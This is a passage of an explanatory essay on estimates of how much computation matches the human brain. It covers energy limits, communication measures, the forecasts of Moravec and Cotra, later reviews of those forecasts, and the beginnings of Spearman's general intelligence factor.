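Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The brain sheds its heat through the blood and skull, which are at about 310 K, so that is the relevant temperature even when the air is colder. With 20 watts, the calculation is:

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules per bit

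20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second

This is Carlsmith's figure. Sandberg gives 1.6×10^22, more than twice as much, because he puts the energy per bit at 1.3×10^-21 joules. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2, about 0.30, instead of the natural logarithm, since the formula then gives that energy.

Even the lower figure is high, because reaching it would require the brain to spend all its energy on erasing bits. Loose estimates suggest that about 40 per cent goes to upkeep, such as making proteins. Excluding this energy would lower the limit only to about 4×10^21.

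### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one. If the computer does not keep the inputs, it erases at least as many bits as one number contains, or eight for an 8-bit operation. Real chips also erase intermediate results. Hänninen and colleagues (2011) estimated that the most efficient digital multipliers erase 8 × n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, which is 512 bits when n is 8. The most FLOP/s that a computer could perform on the brain's power, at the brain's temperature, therefore depends on how wasteful each operation is:

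| Bits erased per FLOP | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7×10^21 |
| 8 (8-bit operation, no waste in between) | 9×10^20 |
| 512 (8-bit digital multiplier) | 10^19 |

These limits apply to computers that work by ordinary FLOPs, and the brain may not work that way. Carlsmith explains the problem by extending his comparison with bridges. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of an old bridge used 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to replace it, but if it is steel and needed very little mortar for its strength, a brick replacement could take many more.

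A computation can also avoid erasing bits. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and stores the 58 along with the answer, 81, it can recover the 23, so it loses no information. Programmers can in theory make every step of a computation reversible in this way. The saved numbers accumulate, but the computer can clear them by copying out the answer and then running the steps backwards. This adds only modestly to the time and memory required. The philosopher of physics David Wallace gave Carlsmith the example of splitting the product of two primes into its factors. Each product corresponds to exactly one pair of primes, so the task requires no erasure, but it can take a great many FLOPs.

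The bound therefore also requires that the smallest useful operation in the brain erase at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP be enough to reproduce what that operation does. If both assumptions hold, 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

Some of the highest estimates exceed this limit. At 8-bit precision, the 2×10^21 FLOP/s estimated for a brain of seven-layer networks would erase at least 1.6×10^22 bits per second, more than twice what 20 watts allows. A Hodgkin-Huxley model for every synapse, at about 10^21 FLOP/s, would slightly exceed the limit too. The brain therefore cannot be doing the arithmetic in these models in the ordinary, irreversible way. They could still be the simplest accurate models of the brain, because simulating a physical process can take more steps than the process itself. Sandberg remarks that synapses must be fairly efficient computers if each one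 does the work of a Hodgkin-Huxley model, but whether they do is disputed.

### How far neurons are from the limit

Neurons give off too much heat for reversible computing, which needs hardware that gives off almost none. Lennie estimated that a spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Each molecule releases about 25 times k × T, so a spike releases nearly a hundred billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

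Sandberg finds a similar gap with a different calculation. Monteforte and Wolf (2010) calculated that a network of simple model neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. At that rate, if 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses 10^11 bits per second. The Landauer minimum for this loss is about 3×10^-10 watts. The brain uses about 70 billion times that much power.

Electronic hardware is also far from the Landauer limit. For each FLOP, a V100 dissipates about a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Kempes and colleagues (2017) found that cells assemble proteins with only about ten times the energy that the limit requires, so evolution can produce very efficient machinery. But a neuron depends on chemicals diffusing across gaps and on boosting signals above background noise, and both generate heat that it cannot recover.

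The same facts give a bound that does not depend on bit erasure. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses roughly 10^20 molecules of ATP per second. If it needs at least one molecule to do the equivalent of a FLOP, 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to match it. Paul Christiano was very willing to bet that it needs at least ten, which would lower the bound to 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument stronger than the one from erased bits. But it relies on a judgement about biological machinery, and the Landauer limit had seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

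Energy arguments can also mislead in the opposite direction. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the capacity of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg calculated that this implies 4×10^20 operations per second, given that an average computer then used 25 nanojoules per operation. If the brain's capacity is instead 10^15 operations per second, the same computers would need 25 megawatts to match it, and ten V100s at full speed would need only 3 kilowatts. Krauss's result depended mainly on how much computation he attributed to the brain.

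### Disagreement over the bound

Most of the physicists Carlsmith interviewed accepted the bound or thought it much too high, but they disagreed about why. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, calls it reasonable but very loose. He compares it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He expects computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation. Doing many complicated operations per erased bit would require nearly reversible hardware, which he thinks unlikely in anything as large and warm as a neuron. He also doubts that much hidden computation happens inside individual neurons, because neurons are similar across species, including simple animals with very few of them.

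Christiano accepts the conclusion but rejects part of this reasoning. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), he argues that the energy needed to erase bits cannot by itself limit the FLOP/s required. If proteins could carry out large matrix multiplications, the Landauer limit would only favour multiplications that lose no information, which are just as useful for deep learning. Brains might have used such operations from the start. Kaplan did not think this was a helpful example of what a brain could do. Christiano bases his own confidence in the conclusion on how hard such hardware would be to build, and says that a brain with it would be far more impressive than any other known biological machinery.

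Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, was the most open to an exception. He thought it possible that some nearly reversible processes contribute to the brain's computation, and that we know too little to rule them out. But he saw no evidence that biological systems do what engineers in his field are trying to do. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, expected the Landauer limit to substantially overestimate the brain's computation, but said a rigorous version of the calculation would take a large research project.

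Carlsmith largely defers to these experts and thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Frank's exception is hard to rule out by experiment, because a process that gives off almost no heat would not show up in the brain's energy budget.

### Merkle's count of nerve signals

An estimate can also start from the energy that the brain's own signals use, instead of the least that any device would need. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, did this for axons wrapped in myelin, an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart. A spike jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor, and the cell has to recharge it. Merkle put the capacitance of one gap and one stretch of sheath at 9×10^-13 farads, and the effective voltage at 0.11 volts:

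½ × 9×10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5×10^-15 joules per jump

He assumed that 10 of the brain's watts go to useful signalling:

10 ÷ (5×10^-15) = 2×10^15 jumps per second

Each jump uses more than a million times the Landauer minimum for one bit, so this figure is far lower than 7×10^21.

Merkle then converted jumps into synaptic operations. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. At a millisecond per synapse, a signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in that time, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That makes about one synapse per millimetre, or one per jump.

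This conversion is the weakest step. It follows a single path through the brain, but an axon branches, and one spike can reach thousands of synapses, so the number of synaptic events per jump could be much higher. Merkle also chose a small myelinated axon. Larger and unmyelinated axons use more energy, which would lower the estimate. Lennie's estimate of energy per spike avoids the conversion because it includes the spike's effects at synapses. At about 2.4×10^-10 joules per spike, 10 watts supports about 4×10^10 spikes per second. If each spike reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, that gives 4×10^13 to 4×10^14 synaptic events per second, which is below Merkle's 2×10^15 and within the range obtained by counting synapses.

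Merkle calls 2×10^15 an upper bound. He bases his final estimate of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second on his synapse count and retina estimate as well as on energy.

### How much of the energy goes to computing

Merkle assigned all the usable energy to moving signals along axons. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) gives some support to this emphasis. It divides the ATP used by the human cortex between computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, and communication, which includes sending spikes along axons. Computation took about 0.2 watts, and long-distance communication took more than 20 times as much. The version published in 2021 raised the ratio to 35.

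If the cortex computed with only those 0.2 watts, its Landauer limit would be about 7×10^19 erasures per second, a hundredth of the limit for the whole brain's 20 watts. Even this limit would be very loose. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the energy per bit that the simplest physical limit requires.

The split between computation and communication depends on how the two are defined. Christiano notes in the Open Philanthropy discussions that they are hard to tell apart over short distances. Even multiplying two numbers consists largely of moving information around.

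Smaller parts would in principle let a brain fit in more computing power, but human axons, the brain's wiring, may already be at or near their minimum physical size, according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*.

### Traversed edges per second

If the brain's resources go mainly to communication, then communication may be a better basis than arithmetic for comparing brains with computers. It is also easier to measure, because spikes carry most long-distance signals, while nobody knows what to count as one of the brain's operations. *Brain performance in TEPS* (AI Impacts, 2015) uses a measure from supercomputing called traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the test, a computer builds a large random graph, which is a set of points joined by links called edges, and searches outward from a starting point until it has followed every edge. The score depends mostly on how fast the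 computer can move data.

A brain cannot take the test, but neurons resemble the points and synapses resemble the edges. AI Impacts therefore counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS

To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two scores for eight leading supercomputers. The ratio was fairly consistent, at about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. Applying it to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

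The traversals are the same synaptic events as in the anatomical estimates, so this method provides no independent evidence about how active the brain is. It adds only the ratio of FLOPs to traversals, which in effect allows 500 to 600 FLOPs per synaptic event. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 after considering what a synapse does.

### Whether the ratio holds for brains

The argument for using the ratio is that evolution and engineers face a similar trade-off. Fast processors are wasted without fast connections, and vice versa, so a good brain or computer should balance the energy and space it gives to each. But the right balance depends on the tasks, the materials and the resources each part needs, and these differ greatly between brains and supercomputers.

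Even among computers, the ratio of computation to communication has changed over time. Christiano points out in the Open Philanthropy discussions that traditional processors did much less computation per unit of communication than the graphics processors now used for AI. Applying the older ratio to the brain would give a very low estimate of its computing power. The supercomputers' arithmetic scores may also include capacity that many programs cannot use. AI Impacts quotes John Gustafson, then at Intel, who thought manufacturers had made this arithmetic so fast that its speed hardly predicted performance on most applications.

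Energy use gives another reason to doubt the estimate. Christiano says that current supercomputers spend comparable amounts of energy on computation and communication, but Levy and Calvert later estimated that communication in the cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation. This could mean that the brain does less computation per signal than a supercomputer, and the estimate is too high. It could also mean that the brain uses very little energy for each computation. Moving data takes a lot of energy in computers too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Chips can reduce the total by using each fetched number many times, so the balance between communication and computation depends on the program as well as the machine.

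The differences between the brain's graph and the test's seem less serious. A neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 connections by AI Impacts' count, compared with about 32 for a point in the test's graph, but the time for this type of search depends mainly on the total number of edges. The brain's connections may also be more local, which would make them easier to follow than random ones.

Christiano compared bytes instead of traversals. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of each spike matters to the nearest millisecond, a spike carries log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. He used this and the lengths of axons to estimate that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 can move ten times as much within the chip and 300 times as much to other chips. If we knew nothing else about the two, we might guess that the V100 can compute at least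 as much as the brain, which would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

The same reasoning applied to memory, where the brain equals 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, would put the brain at 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. The answer therefore changes by a factor of at least 3,000 depending on which feature is compared. Carlsmith gives little weight to either communication estimate.

### Ceilings and central estimates

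The energy-based figures of 10^19 to 7×10^21 FLOP/s are ceilings only if the brain's operations use at least as much energy as each calculation assumes. Merkle's 2×10^15 is a ceiling on jumps along axons, but not strictly on synaptic events or FLOP/s. AI Impacts' range of 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s is meant as a central estimate. The TEPS figure behind it can also serve as a floor, because a computer simulating every connection and spike would have to make at least that many traversals.

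An upper limit far above a central estimate is consistent with that estimate and is no reason to raise it. For example, averaging the exponents of 10^15 and 7×10^21 would give about 3×10^18 FLOP/s, which neither the synapse count nor the energy limit supports.

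## From a figure for the brain to a forecast date

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) combines the methods by judging how much to trust each one, rather than by averaging their results.

| Method | FLOP/s for the brain | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 | Deserves the most weight |
| Scaling up from image networks and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3×10^17 | Weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low |
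| Scaling up from networks trained on retinas | 10^16 to 10^20 | Even weaker evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is too low |
| Energy needed to erase bits | At most 10^19 to 7×10^21 | A higher requirement is unlikely |
| Communication | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3×10^17 | Possibly useful, but he has not checked the estimates |

He concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that the tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 per cent. These probabilities are his own judgement, and he found no consensus among experts.

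Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his main range more convincing than those for figures above it. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a program may not need to model each one. The brain also evolved under tight limits on volume and energy, without ever being redesigned from scratch, so engineers may find more efficient designs. But part of the imbalance is because it is easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

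### From operations per second to a year

To turn a figure for the brain into a date, a forecaster also needs a budget, the computing power that the budget buys now, and the time this takes to double:

years to wait = log2(computing power needed ÷ computing power the budget buys now) × doubling time

Moravec chose a budget of $1,000 because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in a low-end personal computer. He had estimated from the retina that such machines would need 100 million MIPS, which would take 26.6 doublings to reach. He reported that computing power had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, the slower rate gives 2030 and the faster rate gives 2017. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach the required power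 in the 2020s.

The choice of budget matters as much as the figure for the brain. Moravec's later account of his own forecasts shows how both changed:

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
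| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

Between the last two forecasts, his figure for the brain rose tenfold and his budget fell tenfold. With a doubling time of 18 months, these changes should have delayed the date by ten years. The date hardly moved, because new data showed that the price of computing was falling faster than he had thought.

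### How far an error moves the date

An error in the figure for the brain shifts the forecast date more when computing gets cheaper slowly. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the performance per dollar of the graphics processors used for AI has improved by about 30 per cent a year. This is well below the rates Moravec reported.

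| Growth in computing power per dollar | Delay if the brain figure is 10 times higher | Delay if it is a million times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months | 3.3 years | 20 years |
| Doubles every 18 months | 5 years | 30 years |
| Doubles every 24 months | 6.6 years | 40 years |
| Grows 30 per cent a year | 8.8 years | 53 years |

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s therefore covers about 13 years at the fastest rate and 35 years at the slowest.

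A much higher figure for the brain contributed to one of the most sceptical recent forecasts. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) consider when AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 in 15 years. Allowing for the possibility that AGI needs far more or far less computation than a brain, they give a 16 per cent chance that it will run for less than $25 an hour by 2043.

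Using Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s would close their gap of five orders of magnitude. But their forecast of 0.4 per cent is the product of ten probabilities, including those for avoiding wars and inventing cheap robots. Even if low running costs were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5 per cent. It would rise further if cheaper AI also made it easier to produce enough chips, a step they put at 46 per cent.

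### Prices in the 2020s

Moravec's price forecast has been roughly right for processors. At the V100's 2020 price, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP/s, a tenth of his target. If the computing power that $1,000 buys grew by 30 per cent a year, it would reach 10^14 FLOP/s in about 2029.

Shiller's figures imply an earlier date. He estimates that the world can produce AI chips with a combined peak speed of about 10^22 FLOP/s each year, and that spending on cutting-edge hardware in 2025 was about $100 billion:

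10^22 ÷ 10^11 = 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar, or 10^14 for $1,000

Both inputs are rough, and real programs seldom reach a chip's peak speed. Still, both calculations give a date for reaching the target in the decade Moravec named. Reaching Carlsmith's 10^15 for $1,000 would take nearly nine years longer at the same rate, which gives a date between 2034 and 2038.

However, both calculations divide the price of large data-centre chips, which nobody can buy in $1,000 pieces, so neither describes a home computer. The V100 price also excludes the rest of the machine. Both calculations leave out memory too. Storing as much as the brain does would take 3,000 or more V100s, which would cost over $30 million. Cheaper kinds of memory exist, but they deliver data to the processor more slowly.

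For anyone with a larger budget, the hardware arrived much earlier. Moravec's forecast from the late 1970s came true on time, since the largest supercomputers of 1998 could perform a few million MIPS, or a few times 10^12 instructions per second. By 2004, according to Moravec, several supercomputers exceeded 10^13, including one that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The supercomputer Fugaku performs 4×10^17 FLOP/s, which is 400 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

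### Whether computing power sets the pace

The main objection to these forecasts is that a fast computer does nothing useful without the right software. In the 1970s, many AI researchers thought software was the only obstacle. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

Moravec replied that the field had made slow progress because its computers had barely improved. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. Funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so each group bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. From 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read print, transcribe speech and drive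 cars over long distances.

His best example was computer chess. Companies such as IBM lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving through the decades when the rest of AI stood still. Robot vision also depended on computer speed. A computer with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road.

This history is good evidence that slow computers held AI back, but weaker evidence that enough computing power will produce the software, because the methods also changed as the machines got faster. The first good programs for reading print used hand-designed features of letters, and later ones learned the features from examples. Moravec himself credited the progress in chess to "a handful of good ideas" as well as to faster search.

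Moravec expected learning to supply much of the missing software. Factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot, would learn from large sets of examples, and the manufacturer would copy what they learned into every robot. He gave a date only for the robot's computer.

### From running a brain to training one

A learning system can need an enormous amount of training. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games of Go during its training. A person who played ten games a day would need nearly 1,400 years to play as many. A forecast based only on the compute needed to run a system therefore leaves out training, which may take the most compute.

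Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* on training compute. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Training also partly answers the objection about software, because it turns computation and data into programs that nobody knows how to write directly. If researchers know how much training a task takes, they can estimate the computation needed to produce at least some of the missing software.

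The simplest way to estimate training compute from the brain is to count the operations that a person's brain performs while growing up and learning. A billion seconds is about 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is a total number of operations, not a speed. A thousand V100s, which would have cost about $10 million in 2020, could perform that many operations in just under four months at full speed. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives totals between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

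Developers reached totals of this size quickly. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth of the lifetime figure. He also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest run would have passed 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and reached about 6×10^25, or 60 lifetimes, in 2025.

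The lifetime figure assumes that a machine can learn as much as a person from the same amount of experience. Current methods usually need far more examples. A baby also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and the calculation leaves that process out. The figure is therefore more plausible as an optimistic estimate than as a central one.

Cotra gave that estimate only part of the weight. Some of her other estimates multiplied the size of a network comparable to the brain by the amount of data needed to train it. That amount depends on how long the system must act before getting feedback on its performance, which could be seconds or years. Her high-end estimate, above 10^40 FLOP, was the total computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She combined these estimates with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay by Alexander,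 reports the result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that correcting running compute to training compute leaves the basic mistake in place. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues through an imagined dialogue with Moravec and Open Philanthropy that the date of AGI depends on three things:

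- the computing power available each year
- how much researchers know about building minds
- how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but not the other two. The amount of computing power needed should fall as knowledge grows, but we can't predict how fast from the figure for the brain, which reflects only what evolution used, with methods unlike ours.

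Yudkowsky's clearest argument compares computation with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We reject that inference because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use operations just as differently, and that a forecast based on operations seems reasonable only because we know less about that difference.

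He also gives a reason why a machine might need less computation than the brain. Neurons are slow, so the brain can perform only about 100 steps in sequence during a quick act of perception, and it compensates by using many neurons at once. A fast chip can imitate a thousand slow processors by doing their work one piece at a time, but the reverse is not always possible, because each step of a calculation may depend on the one before. Some tasks that occupy very many neurons might therefore take a chip relatively few operations.

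Cotra's report had already considered that developers might take a different route. She estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, reasoning that by then somebody would probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the brain figure gives a rough latest date and does not predict the design. Yudkowsky answered that the expensive route might not work at all. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up and trained in the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

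Events have supported Cotra on this point. Alexander finds that AI has improved since 2020 mainly through more compute and better use of it, and that no new approach had replaced deep learning by 2026. The largest change he identifies came around 2024, when developers began to let models do more computation while answering. Extra training compute has predictably improved AI systems, which also weakens the comparison with watts. But this does not show that a system reaches human ability when its compute equals the brain's.

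### What went wrong with Cotra's date

By early 2026, according to Alexander, most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra's central date of the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. She had already moved it to 2040 in 2022. Most of the error in her original forecast came from one input.

Cotra's model used "effective compute", which multiplies the physical computation in a training run by the efficiency of the algorithms. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's later estimates. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. However, they expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the estimated improvement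 was 200 per cent.

Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image network had become an easy task.

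Alexander describes the distance that the model has to cover as twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing this by the growth per year shows why the rate matters so much:

12 ÷ log10(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years

12 ÷ log10(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years

Using the wrong rate adds ten years to the forecast, while a tenfold error in the figure for the brain would add 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

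This partly supports Yudkowsky, because the error was in the growth of knowledge, which he said nobody could plot. Cotra's rate had also seemed too slow to him. It implied that researchers with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much compute could have matched the AI of 2021, which he found hard to believe. If algorithms instead became three times more efficient each year, they would become about 14 million times more efficient over the same 15 years. However, Epoch AI has since estimated the rate, so it is possible to measure the growth of knowledge.

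The record to late 2026 therefore confirms the forecasts of cheaper hardware and Moravec's broader claim that more computing power would bring more capable AI, but not his figure for the brain. His price forecast would have been just as accurate if the brain needed 10^12 or 10^18 operations per second, because chip prices do not depend on the brain. Even if AGI arrived in a predicted year, that would barely help distinguish 10^14 from 10^15 FLOP/s, since at recent growth rates the two figures lead to dates only a year apart. In early 2026 Alexander still described AGI as not yet invented, and by the autumn people disagreed about whether the newest systems qualified.

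### The brain figure in a count of digital minds

Forecasters now also use the figure to estimate how many AI systems the world's computers could run. Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimates the future number of "digital minds", which he defines as AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence. These traits make them candidates for moral consideration, whether or not they are conscious. One of his two methods divides computing power by the amount that each mind needs:

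number of minds = world AI computing power × share used for digital minds ÷ FLOP/s per mind

For the last term, he takes Carlsmith's 10^15 as one possible value. In his moderate scenario, the world has 6.16×10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. If 0.1 per cent of that computing power runs digital minds, about 616,000 could run at once. Across all his scenarios and shares, the number for 2030 ranges from 780 to 106 million.

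Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match a whole brain, so treating it as the requirement for each mind could make the count of minds too low. Shiller suggests that 10^13 or 10^14 might cover the parts of the brain that matter for having a mind. He also thinks current AI models are a better guide than brains, because future systems will probably not copy biology. Llama-2 7B, a small language model, needs about 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s to process 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. For the much larger Llama-3 405B, he gives 8×10^14, close to Carlsmith's figure for the brain, but his own rule of two FLOPs per parameter for each token gives about 8×10^13.

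The choice affects one of his main conclusions, that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. His other method, based on demand, gives a median of about 250 million in 2035. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, running them all at once would take 3.4 per cent of the computing power in his moderate scenario, well above the 0.001 to 0.1 per cent that he considers most likely. With Llama-2 7B as the standard, 0.1 per cent would be enough to run about 5 billion. Many digital minds would be active for only part of the day, which would reduce the computing power needed at any one time.

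## The general factor in human test scores

A forecaster who asks when machines will match human intelligence assumes that people have a measurable amount of intelligence. Psychologists have examined this assumption for more than a century, mostly by comparing people's scores on mental tests. People who do well on one type of test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Few psychologists doubt this pattern, but they disagree about its cause. Many attribute it to a general factor of intelligence, or g.

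### Spearman's school rankings

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared how pupils at a preparatory school ranked in four subjects, in musical talent and in telling apart two nearly identical tones. He measured how closely the rankings agreed by their correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed order.

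| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they get smaller down almost every column. Spearman thought that a single shared ability would produce this pattern. Suppose each score depends partly on the shared ability, to a degree called its loading, and otherwise on things that affect that score alone. The correlation between two scores is then the product of their loadings. It follows that for any four scores, multiplying the correlations of two pairs should give the same result however we pair them. For classics, English, pitch and music, two of the pairings agree closely:

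classics–pitch × English–music = 0.66 × 0.51 ≈ 0.337

classics–music × English–pitch = 0.63 × 0.54 ≈ 0.340

The fit is looser for the four school subjects, where the products range from 0.47 to 0.53.

Spearman made a much bolder claim from a village school, where he compared ratings of the children's intelligence with how well they distinguished sounds, shades and weights. The average correlation was only 0.38, but errors of measurement make correlations smaller. He corrected for this by using how well the measures of each type agreed among themselves, which was 0.55 for the ratings and 0.25 for the senses:

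0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.02

He published a value of 1.01. A second method, which compared combined rankings, gave 0.96 in one version, and he took the average of his results to be 1. He concluded that whatever the senses have in common is the same thing that the intelligence ratings have in common. To test the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of marks on a target, and the formula correctly gave 1.00. But the 1.01 depends heavily on the low correlation between the senses. If that correlation had been 0.35 instead of 0.25, the formula would have given 0.87.

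In 1904, Charles Spearman cautiously described the common element as a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he later regarded it as a form of "mental energy".

### A worked example with four tests

Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising many correlations with a few underlying variables. A closely related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. Suppose that four tests each have a variance of 1 and that every pair correlates at 0.5. The tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal. By convention the squares of the weights add up to 1, which makes each weight ½. The variance of the weighted sum is:

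¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

The 4 comes from the tests' own variances, and the 12 from their six pairs, each of which counts twice. The total variance of the four tests is 4, so the first component, with a variance of 2.5, accounts for 62.5 per cent of it. The other three components account for 12.5 per cent each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 25 per cent.

For n tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is:

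(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

Spearman's six scores have unequal correlations, but their first component accounts for about 68 per cent.

Factor analysis in the strict sense also separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. In the example, each test has a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, on the common factor, because the product of two tests' loadings must equal their correlation of 0.5. The factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variance. The component's share is higher because the weighted sum also includes some of what is specific to each test.

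Any set of tests that all correlate positively has a first component of this type, and the same calculation works for other scores, such as AI models' benchmark results. The share of variance describes differences between people, so it doesn't mean that half of anyone's thinking is general. An ability that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to the variance, however much their thinking depends on it.

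### How well g holds up

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in real intelligence tests. If ten tests were equally correlated and the first component accounted for 50 per cent of their variance, the correlation between any two would be about 0.44. But *g versus c* points out that correlations between single questions on IQ tests are often low, zero or even negative.

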